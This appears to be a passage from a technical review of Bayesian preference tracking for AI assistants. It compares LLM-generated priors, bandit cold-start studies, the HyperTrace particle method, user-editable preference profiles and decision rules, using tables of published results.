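| New cars, China | 1.100 | 1.313 | 1.150 | 1.215 | 0.987 |
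| Electric or petrol car | 0.697 | 1.276 | 0.689 | 1.159 | 0.623 |
| Beer | 1.098 | 1.314 | 1.048 | 1.056 | 0.932 |
| Credit cards | 0.693 | 0.758 | 0.672 | 0.685 | 0.548 |

For Chinese car buyers, Agentic-Priors is 7 points more accurate than the uninformed prior, but its confident mistakes give it a slightly worse log-loss, though that difference isn't statistically significant. For electric cars and credit cards, which are choices between two options, a coin toss has a log-loss of 0.693, and the LLM's prior barely improves on that. AutoElicit is worse than no information on six of the seven datasets. On credit cards, it picks the right offer 66% of the time but still has a worse log-loss than the coin toss.

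### Direct prediction with the same information

At cold start, direct prediction was less accurate than Agentic-Priors on six datasets and level with it on beer. The accuracy gap was statistically significant in London, at 17.7 points, and on credit cards, at 6.6 points. Direct prediction's log-loss was significantly worse on the Swiss, London, US car and electric car data, and significantly better on none. On the electric car data, it was about as accurate as a coin toss, but its log-loss was 1.159 because its predictions were so confident.

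Bayes' rule can't explain a gap between direct prediction and Agentic-Priors at cold start, since there is nothing yet to update on. Both methods use the same LLM and profile, but the LLM weighs the options itself in direct prediction, whereas a formula weighs them in Agentic-Priors. Qiu and colleagues' experiment with Gemma 2 also suggests that LLMs have trouble with this weighing, as the model scored only 38% even with the exact belief written into its prompt.

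Arcanjo and colleagues then revealed each user's choices one at a time to both the tracker and the LLM. The LLM's direct predictions fell further behind the tracker's on the Swiss, beer and two car-buying datasets, by up to 17 points. On the other three datasets, direct prediction improved about as fast as the tracker but started out less accurate. Direct prediction was not significantly more accurate than the tracker at any stage.

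To study how GPT-3.5 Turbo uses examples in its prompt, Capstick and colleagues inferred the coefficients of a linear formula from the model's predictions. The formula fitted the predictions reliably on only two of five datasets, and the model's response to new data resembled Bayesian updating on only one of those two.

This is good evidence that a small LLM should state trade-offs and leave the arithmetic to a program. It is weaker evidence about direct prediction in general, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is very old, and Arcanjo and colleagues tested direct prediction with only one 32-billion-parameter model, which wasn't allowed to reason before answering. They tried seven other models as sources of the prior, but not as direct predictors.

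### How long the advantage lasts

The user's choices soon make the prior less important. On the London, electric car and beer data, the uninformed tracker caught up in accuracy after a single choice, although a gap in log-loss remained. On the Swiss, US car and credit card data, the LLM's prior was still 2 to 4 points ahead at the last stage that every user reached.

Arcanjo and colleagues also tested the effects of the prior's mean and covariance separately by combining the LLM's mean with the covariance from the hierarchical Bayes model. At cold start this changed accuracy by at most two points, so the LLM's disadvantage against real population data lies in its stated trade-offs. The covariance mattered much more once choices arrived. After eleven credit card choices, accuracy was 70.9% with the fixed width, 77.5% with the LLM's mean and the population covariance, and 77.9% with the full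 hierarchical model. A covariance fitted to real people captures which preferences vary most and which go together, so each choice also carries information about features it didn't directly test, whereas the fixed-width Gaussian treats all coefficients as equally uncertain and unrelated.

### What the prior is worth in surveyed users

To measure the value of the LLM's knowledge, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted hierarchical Bayes models to surveys of increasing size and found the survey size at which these models made better cold-start predictions than the LLM. They call this size the exchange rate.

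| Dataset | Exchange rate in log-loss | Exchange rate in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 10 | 6 |
| London trips | 18 | fewer than 6 |
| New cars, US | 7 | fewer than 2 |
| New cars, China | 6 | 3 |
| Electric or petrol car | 18 | fewer than 3 |
| Beer | 38 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 12 | 4 |

In log-loss, the LLM replaces a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. Each person answered several questions, so the 38 beer drinkers represent about 300 choices. The figure of 65 for beer is very uncertain (95% interval 19 to 432). The figure of 6 for Chinese car buyers also needs care, because the LLM's prior had a worse log-loss there than using no information. The prior beats the smallest surveys only because models fitted to so few people are badly overconfident.

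A company that has recorded the choices of a few dozen customers would usually do better to fit a model to those choices than to rely on the LLM's prior. The prior is useful for the first customers of a new service.

Most of the prior's value comes from the LLM's knowledge of the task. Arcanjo and colleagues repeated the test with each profile replaced by a generic phrase such as "a US car buyer". The exchange rate in log-loss stayed about the same on five datasets, and fell from 10 to 6 on the Swiss data and from 38 to 22 on beer. On credit cards, accuracy was 3 points higher with the generic phrase than with a profile giving the customer's age, gender and income. The hierarchical models also gained little from the profiles, except on London and beer, so the small gains seem to be due more to the profiles than to the LLM. Knowing that a customer is 50 and earns $40,000 does little to predict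 whether they prefer a rebate to a longer grace period. Profiles helped most in London, where they raised accuracy by 15 points and included facts that directly limit how a person travels, such as whether they have a driving licence.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, found a similar result outside preference learning. They asked LLMs to estimate 178 statistics about salaries, company finance and health, and the resulting priors were about as informative as five samples from the real data.

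### Stated ranges that are too narrow

Because the width is fixed at 1, it doesn't use any information the LLM may have about its own uncertainty. Arcanjo and colleagues tried asking the LLM for a plausible range around each answer, but the ranges were far too narrow. The log-loss figures below are for the Swiss travellers.

| Width of the prior | At cold start | After six choices |
|---|---|---|
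| The LLM's stated ranges | 0.883 | 0.842 |
| Stated ranges, 16 times wider | 0.975 | 0.618 |
| Spread of eight separate answers | 0.821 | 0.765 |
| Fixed width of 1 | 0.853 | 0.624 |

With the ranges as stated, six choices hardly improved the predictions. The researchers had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the tracker learned as fast as it did with the fixed width, and by then the cold-start predictions were much worse.

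Under the shrinkage formula, a prior that is too narrow slows learning severely because it gives the user's own choices too little weight. If the correct prior width equals the standard error of the estimate from those choices, they should get half the weight. With a prior 16 times too narrow, they get only 1/257, or about 0.4%.

Asking the LLM the same question eight times and using the spread of its answers gave the best cold-start log-loss in the table, but the prior was still too narrow to learn from. The spread mostly reflects randomness in how the LLM generates text, so the LLM can answer "45 francs" all eight times even when commuters differ widely.

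Renda and colleagues found that LLMs were overconfident about company finance and health but underconfident about salaries, and that an LLM's confidence was generally a poor guide to its accuracy. A single correction factor is therefore unlikely to work for every task.

### Priors for systems that learn from clicks

Many recommenders are bandits, programs that repeatedly pick something to show and learn only from the response to it. They have the same cold-start problem. Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, addressed it by having an LLM simulate users and training the bandit on the simulated choices before using it with real users.

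*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of LLM priors, at the online comics platform Naver Webtoon. The system shows people other readers' comments to encourage them to click through to a comic. Its belief is about how often a group defined by age and gender clicks on each comment, so it tracks group responses rather than one person's preferences. The system chooses which comments to show by Thompson sampling, which picks options using random draws from the belief.

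GPT-4.1 scores each comment's appeal, and the system treats the score as the click rate from 40 imaginary showings. A comment with a score of 0.25 starts as if 10 of 40 people had clicked on it. The scores are far too high as click probabilities. The prompt told GPT-4.1 to expect 0.10 to 0.30 for a typical comment, while real users clicked about 1.8% of the time. The scores can still help if they rank the comments roughly correctly.

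For four weeks, the platform randomly assigned about 595,000 users to each of three priors: a uniform prior, a "Gender Prior" that adjusts the score for appeal to men or women, and a "Content Prior" that favours comments expressing what is distinctive about a comic. The Gender Prior raised the click rate by 1.48%, which was not statistically significant, while the Content Prior lowered it by a statistically significant 5.68%.

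The results are better for comments with little history. Among comments already shown 10 to 49 times, the Gender Prior raised the click rate by 9.51% and the Content Prior by 7.76%. But neither had a significant effect on comments with fewer than 10 showings, where a prior ought to matter most. These breakdowns are less trustworthy than the overall result, because the priors influence which comments get shown often enough to enter each group.

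### When the prior is wrong

Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, studied how bad an LLM's simulated choices can be before they do harm. They used three surveys, about COVID-19 vaccines, immigration and holiday destinations, and measured regret, which here is the number of times the bandit picks the wrong option. Then they deliberately reversed some of the simulated choices. With 10,000 vaccine choices simulated by GPT-4o, the results were:

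| Simulated choices reversed | Change in regret compared with a cold start |
|---|---|
| None | 11.5% lower |
| 30% | 7.5% lower |
| 40% | 3.0% lower |
| 50% | 7.8% higher |
| 70% | 32.4% higher |

Reversing half of the answers to a two-way question leaves pure noise, so it may seem odd that the bandit does worse than with no prior at all. The reason is confidence. The noise cancels out to roughly no opinion, but the bandit treats it as an opinion backed by 10,000 observations and is slow to change it. Bayley and colleagues' theory captures this in a quantity called the prior error:

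B₀ = √[(θ₀ − θ*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ*)]

Here θ₀ is the prior's estimate of the weights, θ* is the true weights, and A₀ grows with the amount of simulated data. The same error in the prior therefore raises regret more when the prior is more confident. With 70% of the simulated choices reversed, a prior built from 1,000 choices raised regret by 8%, and one built from 10,000 raised it by 32%.

Bayley and colleagues also replaced up to 70% of the choices with random ones. The bandit never did worse than a cold start, but they overstate this result when they conclude that this kind of noise is mild. A random answer to a two-way question matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% of the answers reverses only 35%. Judging by the table, deliberately reversing 35% would probably have been harmless too.

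An LLM's unaltered answers can also do harm. On the holiday survey, simulated choices from Alibaba's Qwen 3 raised regret by 1.4% to 2.5%, while GPT-4o's lowered it by 1.7% to 3.8%. The harm is small, but a developer would have trouble predicting it. The prior error correctly ranked the best and worst models on each survey, but calculating it requires real people's choices, which a new service lacks.

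An LLM's prior may also become less useful when the model is updated. Bayley and colleagues got consistently larger benefits from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo about nine months older than the one in their main experiments. Different models can disagree widely. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs how likely various travellers were to fly to each of 300 US airports. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of the travellers. The researchers had no data on real travellers, so they couldn't tell which version was more accurate.

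Arcanjo and colleagues found much less disagreement when they tried seven other models, perhaps because the value of an hour's travel is a narrower question than where somebody wants to go. On the Swiss data, six of the seven came within two points of the original model's accuracy, while the exception, Google's Gemma 3 12B, gave implausibly large sums of money. Its accuracy fell by only 5 points, but its log-loss rose to 1.95, far worse than the 1.09 from a prior with no information.

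## Preference models written in natural language

An assistant that writes for people has to learn their preferences for qualities such as tone, tact, depth and caution. Unlike a flight's price or duration, these qualities have no published numbers.

One option is to keep the feature weights but use a neural network to produce the features. An embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers, often several thousand, and the tracker could learn a weight for each. But two replies differ on nearly all of these numbers, so a choice between them reveals very little about which differences mattered. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably chose Brown for its small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet, but a model that treats all differences alike would give class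 size no more weight than alphabetical order.

Another option is a short list of named features. Wojtowicz and colleagues had an LLM draw up such lists for four domains. The 15 features it listed for chatbot replies, such as conciseness, depth and formality, captured only 6% of the variation between the replies' embeddings, compared with 15% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. This suggests that replies are hard to reduce to a short list, though it doesn't measure how well the features predict choices, since replies also vary in subject matter.

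A single weight also can't represent a preference that depends on the situation. A programmer might want three lines when fixing a bug and three pages when learning a new language, but a weight on length has to be either positive or negative.

A sentence can easily describe a preference that depends on context, such as "prefers short answers when fixing bugs and long ones when learning", so some trackers use sentences as their candidate preference models. The drawback is that an LLM has to supply the likelihoods, and because there are infinitely many sentences, it also has to propose the candidates.

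### Tracking a few hypotheses at a time

Because no program can list every sentence, the tracker keeps a handful, each with a weight. Statisticians call these weighted hypotheses particles, and they call the methods that update them as evidence arrives sequential Monte Carlo. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) was an early attempt to have an LLM propose the particles, which were sentences describing a hidden rule. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) did the same for guesses about what another agent is thinking.

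Suppose a tracker has five hypotheses about what matters most to a user who asks programming questions. The user first picks a few lines of code over a long explanation full of warnings, then picks a one-sentence answer without code over a long answer with code. The likelihoods below are made up.

| What matters most | Starting weight | Likelihood of first choice | New weight | Likelihood of second choice | New weight |
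|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Working code | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Explanation | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Warnings about risks | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Friendly tone | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

So far this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The difference is that the tracker now has most of its weight on one hypothesis and spends as much computing on the other four. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

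ESS = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₅²)

The effective sample size (ESS) is 5 when all five particles have equal weight and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In the example, the ESS falls from 5 to 3.6 after the first choice and to 2.2 after the second. A common rule is to resample when the ESS drops below half the number of particles, which is 2.5 here.

Resampling draws five new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, then resets each weight to 0.20. A typical draw contains three copies of "brevity" and one each of "warnings" and "friendly tone", so the total weight on brevity is 0.60, close to the 0.64 it had before. But "working code" and "explanation" are gone, and as in the all-or-nothing tracker, no later choice can bring them back.

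After a few more rounds, all five particles could be copies of "brevity". This is called collapse, and the ESS doesn't detect it, because five identical particles with equal weights still give an ESS of 5. A tracker therefore needs some way to add new hypotheses.

With so few particles, the order of the evidence also matters, which it doesn't in an exact update. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, modelled a game in which people guess a category from examples. People who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that guess even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. If 31 came late in the sequence, they tended to settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. A particle tracker that used an LLM to propose hypotheses behaved the same way. People anchored more strongly when distracted,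 and the researchers reproduced this by cutting the particles from 70 to 20.

### How HyperTrace works

HyperTrace, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, uses only five particles. It learns from turns in which the user sees several replies and picks one.

To skip uninformative turns, the filter prompts the LLM five times to judge whether a turn is evidence of a preference, and uses the majority answer. On one dataset it skipped 49% of turns, often because one reply was worse for any user.

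If the turn counts, the LLM summarises how the replies differ, then revises or replaces each of the five hypotheses based on the user's choice. For example, if someone who asked for shooting games turns down several suggestions, the LLM might change "likes competitive shooters" to "likes realistic, skill-based deathmatch modes". If the LLM proposes replacing most of the hypotheses, HyperTrace starts again with a new set.

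Next, the LLM scores every reply under every hypothesis, and a softmax turns the scores into likelihoods. The sharpness is fixed at 1, so how much a choice shifts the weights depends on how widely the LLM spreads its scores. HyperTrace then updates the weights as in the five-particle example, and resamples if the ESS is too low.

To prevent collapse, HyperTrace compares the hypotheses' embeddings and merges any that are nearly the same. The LLM then fills the freed places with hypotheses about aspects of the replies that the others don't cover. In a test on 28 users, this gave 58.8% accuracy, compared with 56.0% for merely rewording the duplicates.

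When the conversation ends, HyperTrace blends the weights into a long-term store:

new stored weight = (1 − α) × old stored weight + α × final weight

α = (1 − e⁻ⁿ) × √(1 − H)

Here n is the number of turns that counted, and H is the entropy of the final weights, scaled so that it is 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight and 1 when all five are equal. If the programming example ended after its two choices, without resampling, α would be 0.51, and a stored weight of 0.30 on brevity would rise to 0.48. Three turns that put all the weight on one hypothesis give an α of 0.95, so a short but decisive conversation can almost completely replace the stored weights.

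Each stored hypothesis has a topic label. At the start of a new conversation, the LLM selects which hypotheses to reuse from the five closest to the user's opening message.

Finally, the LLM condenses the stored and current hypotheses into a short profile, which it reads before writing a reply or predicting a choice. The weights help determine what goes into the profile, but no fixed rule computes the prediction from them. HyperTrace is therefore closer to direct prediction with carefully kept notes than to the Bayesian Assistant's belief-based prediction.

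### Results

Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on 50 users from PRISM and 50 from *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), all with more than 20 turns. PRISM contains ratings from 1,500 real people. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they rated up to four replies to their opening message and two replies at each later turn. The "chosen" reply is the one with the highest rating, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) breaks ties at random, so some choices are random. The users in PersonaMem-v2 are simulated and mostly reveal their preferences indirectly.

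All the methods in the table except Hydra, a small trained model, used GPT-5, which is now well behind the best models. The figures are the share of choices each method predicted correctly after 20 turns.

| Method | PRISM | PersonaMem-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| HyperTrace | 61.4% | 37.7% |
| Running summary of up to ten points (Dynamic Cheatsheet) | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning over the last five turns | 51.6% | 29.2% |
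| Trained ranking model (Hydra) | 50.8% | 26.2% |
| Five hypotheses drawn afresh from the whole history (HyperAlign) | 49.6% | 29.0% |
| Five similar past turns | 46.9% | 27.9% |

PRISM conversations average 3.4 turns, with four replies to choose from at the first turn and two at the others. Random guessing would therefore be right about 43% of the time, and the best result is only 18 points higher. The test is also small, since the 50 PRISM users had 1,206 turns in total and only about 200 of those came after a user's twentieth. With so few predictions, the 7-point lead over the running summary could be due to luck, though the similar lead on PersonaMem-v2, which had more than 300 such turns, makes that less likely.

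Shen and colleagues then removed one part of HyperTrace at a time and repeated the PRISM test:

| Version | Accuracy | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4% | $0.028 |
| Without topic labels | 55.7% | $0.021 |
| Without the long-term store | 54.9% | $0.025 |
| Without gradual blending into the store | 54.6% | $0.025 |
| Without skipping | 50.5% | $0.041 |

Skipping uninformative turns seems to matter most, and it also saves money. The most interesting result for belief tracking is in the third row, where a weighted set of five hypotheses with no long-term store scored 54.9%, about the same as a plain running summary. Much of HyperTrace's lead may therefore come from its filter and long-term store rather than from reweighting the hypotheses. None of the ablations tests this by giving the hypotheses equal weights and keeping everything else the same.

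HyperTrace loses less accuracy than the running summary when feedback is missing. Shen and colleagues tested this with a cheaper version that uses GPT-5 Mini for the simpler steps and costs 1.3 cents per turn instead of 2.8. When they withheld 80% of the choices, its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 55.7%, while the running summary's fell from 54.4% to 45.8%. On the 20 users who changed conversations most often, HyperTrace scored 53.0% and the summary 42.2%.

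None of these tests measured calibration. Shen and colleagues did find that GPT-5 gave nearly the same choice probabilities when it scored the same replies again, but they note that this isn't evidence of calibration, since a model can be consistently overconfident. Measuring calibration would have taken little extra work, because HyperTrace already computes a probability for each reply under each hypothesis. The weighted average of these probabilities across hypotheses, taken before the user chooses, would be a forecast that could be scored with log-loss.

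### Whether the weights are a posterior

HyperTrace's weights look like posterior probabilities, but they differ in several ways.

The most important problem is that the LLM rewrites the hypotheses after seeing a choice and then scores them on that same choice. Suppose one hypothesis is "prefers short answers" and the user picks a long answer about visa rules. The likelihood of that choice under the original hypothesis is perhaps 0.1. The LLM changes the hypothesis to "prefers short answers except on legal matters", which raises the likelihood to 0.9. This is nine times as high as it should be, because the exception was added to fit the choice.

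If the LLM rewrites all five hypotheses to fit the user's choice, all five likelihoods will be high and the weights will barely move. The information from the choice is then in the wording of the hypotheses, and the weights don't reflect how uncertain the tracker should be.

The rewritten hypothesis also keeps the weight of the one it replaced. HyperTrace never checks whether "except on legal matters" fits the user's earlier choices. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoid this by rescoring every revised hypothesis on all the evidence so far. They also use a prior that favours short descriptions, which penalises hypotheses that fit the evidence by adding exceptions.

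Even that doesn't fully correct for the LLM having seen the evidence before proposing. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) explains why for a related problem, in which an LLM proposes concepts that might predict an outcome such as a patient's return to hospital. If the LLM sees all the data and the method treats its proposals as draws from the posterior, the correction for bad proposals cancels out and the method accepts everything. If the LLM sees no data, the correction works but most of the proposals are useless. The paper's method therefore shows the LLM a random half of the data and tests its proposal on the other half. The paper proves that this finds the right concepts as the data grow, even if the LLM approximates Bayesian inference poorly.

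When a user has made only four choices, splitting the data leaves little in each part. A simpler remedy would be to score the existing hypotheses on each new choice before rewriting them, then score the rewritten ones starting with the next choice.

HyperTrace's hypotheses can also often be true together. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a recipe with tortillas and canned salmon, and the five hypotheses are that the user wants concise instructions, a baked dish, all the listed ingredients, brief serving suggestions and no digressions. All five could easily be true at once. Probabilities that sum to one make sense only for hypotheses that exclude each other, so a weight of 0.3 here is better read as a rating of importance than as a 30% chance of being right.

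Shen and colleagues are careful to call the method "SMC-style" (for sequential Monte Carlo) and to describe the weights as relative support. The accuracy figures aren't affected, because HyperTrace predicts each choice before receiving it. But a developer shouldn't use the weights as probabilities, for example to decide whether a prediction is certain enough for the assistant to act on without asking.

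### Averaging over hypotheses

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, July 2026) stays closer to textbook Bayesian inference. Its hypotheses are also sentences, but each one is a complete rule for making predictions. To predict a new case, an LLM applies each rule separately, and a program takes a weighted vote or average of the answers. The prediction therefore reflects the uncertainty about which rule is right, whereas HyperTrace relies on the LLM to interpret a written profile.

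They tried two ways of updating ten hypotheses. In the first, an LLM proposes a revision of each hypothesis, and the program compares how well the old and new versions fit the latest batch of data. It always accepts a better version, and accepts a worse one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new version's likelihood to the old one's. The second method reweights the hypotheses using the last 40 data points, resamples them when the effective sample size falls below half the number of hypotheses, and has the LLM revise the copies, making bolder changes to those that fit badly.

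Keeping several hypotheses helps little unless the program also tests them against the data. The clearest result comes from a task in which the LLM has to discover that a sequence's label depends on whether its digits have an even sum. The second method got every test case right. A single hypothesis, revised without any filter, averaged 87%. A majority vote among five such hypotheses did worse, at 67%, because the wrong ones outvoted the right one. Without the accept-or-reject step, the first method's accuracy fell from 97% to 75%.

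These aren't exact posteriors either. The full acceptance formula includes the prior probability of each sentence and the probability that the LLM would propose it, but Zhang and colleagues drop both because they can't compute them. Their LLM is also given the batch of data that the program then uses to score its revision, so the method has the same circularity as HyperTrace.

It's unclear how much of this would carry over to preferences. Zhang and colleagues used one model, Llama 3 70B, on seven small artificial tasks with 100 training examples each. Most of those tasks have a clear rule, but a user's taste in prose may not. The method also took about 15 times as long as revising a single hypothesis. Encouragingly, the ten hypotheses agreed unanimously on the tasks where the second method was perfect, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a 70% vote is right 70% of the time.

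### Preferences that change or depend on the topic

Bayes' rule as used so far assumes that preferences stay fixed. Suppose a tracker has two hypotheses, brevity and detail, and each choice favours one of them by four to one. If a user picks brief replies ten times and then changes their mind, it takes ten detailed choices to make the two hypotheses equally likely again. The usual remedy is to give older choices gradually less weight. If the tracker shrinks the accumulated evidence (the logarithm of the odds) by 20% before each new choice, detail becomes the more likely hypothesis after three detailed choices.

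Most preferences don't change most of the time. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 interests in real engagement data and classed 77% as reinforced over time, 8% as emerging and 13% as fading. *HorizonBench* surveyed 160 people for 13 weeks and found that 17.5% of the life events they had planned, such as a new experience, were followed by large shifts in several related preferences. A tracker that forgets everything at the same rate will lose a lot of information that is still accurate.

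In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) point out that a user who switches from concise to detailed answers still wants them to be accurate. Their system learns numerical features instead of sentences and tracks its certainty about each combination of features. When a prediction is worse than usual for that user, the system becomes less certain about only the features involved. On PRISM with simulated preference changes, it beat methods that forget uniformly by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as a system with no exploration.

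HyperTrace treats many apparent changes in a user's preferences as differences between topics. A user may want terse answers about code and expansive ones about family, and topic labels let HyperTrace keep both preferences. If a hypothesis also holds on new topics, HyperTrace widens its scope. In one case, HyperTrace learned from a conversation about relationships that a user liked gentle, self-caring advice, and applied this when the user later asked about a creative block.

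Information marked as not to be remembered can still affect a user's profile, though. One simulated user's interest in African literary classics was marked this way. HyperTrace correctly recorded that it shouldn't assume this interest, but it also generated hypotheses about postcolonial literature from the same turn, and those ended up in the profile.

Changes that the user never mentions are the hardest to detect. In an example from *HorizonBench*, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct answers. The conversations mention the new job but not the new preference. Even with only the relevant conversations in the prompt, GPT-6 Astra answered 27% of 200 such questions correctly and Gemini 4 answered 58%. Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised these figures by 22 and 11 points. The models could use the new preference but often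 failed to infer it. HyperTrace learns only from choices between replies, so it would probably also miss the change until the user started rejecting Socratic answers.

An assistant can ask when it isn't sure whether a preference still holds. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed people 500 conversations and asked which reply they preferred. When the user's preference was well established, people chose the reply that acted on it directly 90% of the time. When the user's preference had become uncertain, they chose that reply only 9% of the time and mostly preferred replies that asked, checked or offered several options.

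Eight LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, acted mainly on the old preference in 59% of their replies to uncertain cases. Yet they picked a suitable reply 82% of the time when choosing from four options, so they could often recognise the right approach even when they didn't use it. This supports using an explicit tracker, because a program can check whether the leading hypothesis has a weight of 0.9 or 0.4 and prompt the LLM accordingly. For the reasons above, HyperTrace's weights would need testing before anyone used them this way.

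### Letting users correct the belief

Unlike an embedding, a belief written in plain language is something the user can read and object to. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much this helps in two experiments, one with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films.

An LLM first gave reasons for preferring each option in a range of pairs and condensed these into ten named features, such as "emotional depth" and "action intensity" for films. For each feature, the LLM then compared the options, and a regression found the direction in the embeddings that matched its judgments. The preference model is still a list of weights, but each weight has a name and can be turned into a sentence like "You aren't into action intensity".

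Each participant made 20 choices. One group only chose. After each choice, a second group saw three sentences that the model had inferred from it and could keep or remove each one. A third group could move each sentence along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program averaged the corrections into a set of weights, θ̄, and fitted the final weights, θ, by minimising:

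(misfit to the choices) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The last term pulls the fitted weights towards the user's corrections, and μ sets how strongly. In Bayesian terms, the corrections shift the centre of a Gaussian prior. The result is a single best estimate of the weights, not a distribution over them.

The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices left out of the fitting. The first row compares the ten named features with ten random directions in the embeddings. The other two rows compare the named features with and without the user's corrections.

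| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named features, no corrections | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Most of the benefit came from starting with sensible features. Corrections added a few points in three of the four cases and helped most when the model had seen few choices. These figures depend on settings that the researchers tuned afterwards, using other participants' data. With the settings used during the experiment, the gains from corrections shrank to between 0.1 and 1.8 points, and only the largest was statistically significant. A developer with a new product would need a pilot study to choose the settings.

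Evidence can be counted twice here as well. Each sentence is based on a choice that is already in the first term of the formula. If a user clicks "keep" without reading the sentence, that choice is counted again as a correction.

People liked the corrected profiles more in every case, by 0.5 to 1.4 points on a six-point scale. This was true even of film viewers who could only keep or remove sentences, although their corrections didn't make the predictions more accurate. They may have liked the profiles more because they recognised their own edits. A user's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it predicts what they will choose. The experiments didn't cover chatbot replies, where the named features captured the least and a written preference would be most useful.

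## Turning a belief into a recommended option

A belief assigns a probability to each candidate preference model, but the user needs one flight. Several rules can turn a belief into a recommended flight, and different rules can produce different recommendations from the same belief.

### Four decision rules

This example continues the worked update with four candidates, starting from the softmax tracker's belief after the user picked a cheap, slow flight. The same user now has to choose between two new flights. Flight P has a price of 0.4 and a duration of 0.8. Flight Q has a price of 0.5 and a duration of 0.2, so it costs slightly more and is much faster.

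| Candidate | Probability | Weights (price, duration) | Utility of P | Utility of Q | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.535 | (−1, 0) | −0.40 | −0.50 | P |
| B | 0.008 | (0, −1) | −0.80 | −0.20 | Q |
| C | 0.116 | (−1, −1) | −1.20 | −0.70 | Q |
| D | 0.341 | (−1, −0.5) | −0.80 | −0.60 | Q |

The simplest rule is to act on the most probable candidate. That is A, so the assistant recommends P and ignores the other three candidates.

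The assistant can also take a vote, adding up the probabilities of the candidates that favour each flight and recommending the flight with the larger total. P gets 53.5% and Q gets 46.5%, so the assistant again recommends P. If users always take their favourite, this rule gives the best chance of matching the user's choice. It agrees with the first rule here only because A has more than half of the probability. With the flatter belief produced by a sharpness of β = 1, A is still the most probable candidate at 34.5%, but the other three together give Q 65.5%, so the vote would recommend Q.

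The assistant can also maximise expected utility, the average of an option's utility over the candidates, weighted by the belief. The review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with first deriving this principle from axioms. P has an expected utility of −0.632 and Q has −0.555, so the assistant would recommend Q. Q scores higher because wrongly recommending it loses the user only 0.1 in utility, if they are A, whereas wrongly recommending P loses them 0.2 if they are D, 0.5 if C and 0.6 if B.

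Thompson sampling, which Naver Webtoon used to choose comments, draws one candidate at random from the belief and acts on it. It would recommend P 53.5% of the time and match the user's favourite 50.2% of the time (0.535² + 0.465²), compared with 53.5% for always recommending P. Randomness helps when an assistant learns only about what it recommends, since a comment that nobody sees gets no clicks. In the flight task, the user reveals their favourite whatever the assistant recommends, so random recommendations would reduce accuracy without providing extra information.

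### Why the average weights are enough

When utility is a weighted sum, the Bayesian Assistant's rule of using the average weights is the same as maximising expected utility. Writing x for a flight's features and θ for a candidate's weights:

EU(x) = Σ P(θ) × (θ · x) = (Σ P(θ) × θ) · x

The sum in the last bracket is the posterior mean of the weights. In the example it is −0.992 for price and −0.2945 for duration. Flight P's utility under those weights is −0.992 × 0.4 − 0.2945 × 0.8 = −0.632, as before.

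This shortcut doesn't require preferences for different features to be independent, although Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute it to that assumption. The average weight on price is the same regardless of how price and duration preferences are related. The tracker still has to keep the full distribution, because the next update depends on it.

The shortcut doesn't work for preference models written as sentences, because there is no average of "prefers short answers" and "prefers a gentle tone".

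### The likeliest favourite and the best recommendation

Qiu and colleagues score the Bayesian Assistant on how often it matches the user's choice, but its rule maximises something else. In the example it would recommend Q, although under its belief 53.5% of users would prefer P. Qiu and colleagues describe the Bayesian Assistant's performance as the best anyone could expect from any system. That is right about how it updates its belief, but a program with the same belief that recommended the option the user was most likely to prefer would match the simulated users at least as often on average. The highest possible match rate may therefore be above 81%, though probably only slightly, since the candidates that remain plausible after five rounds mostly lead to the same choice among new flights.

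For a real traveller, maximizing expected utility is usually better than maximizing match rate, because recommending a flight that is slightly too expensive lowers match rate as much as recommending one that ruins the trip.

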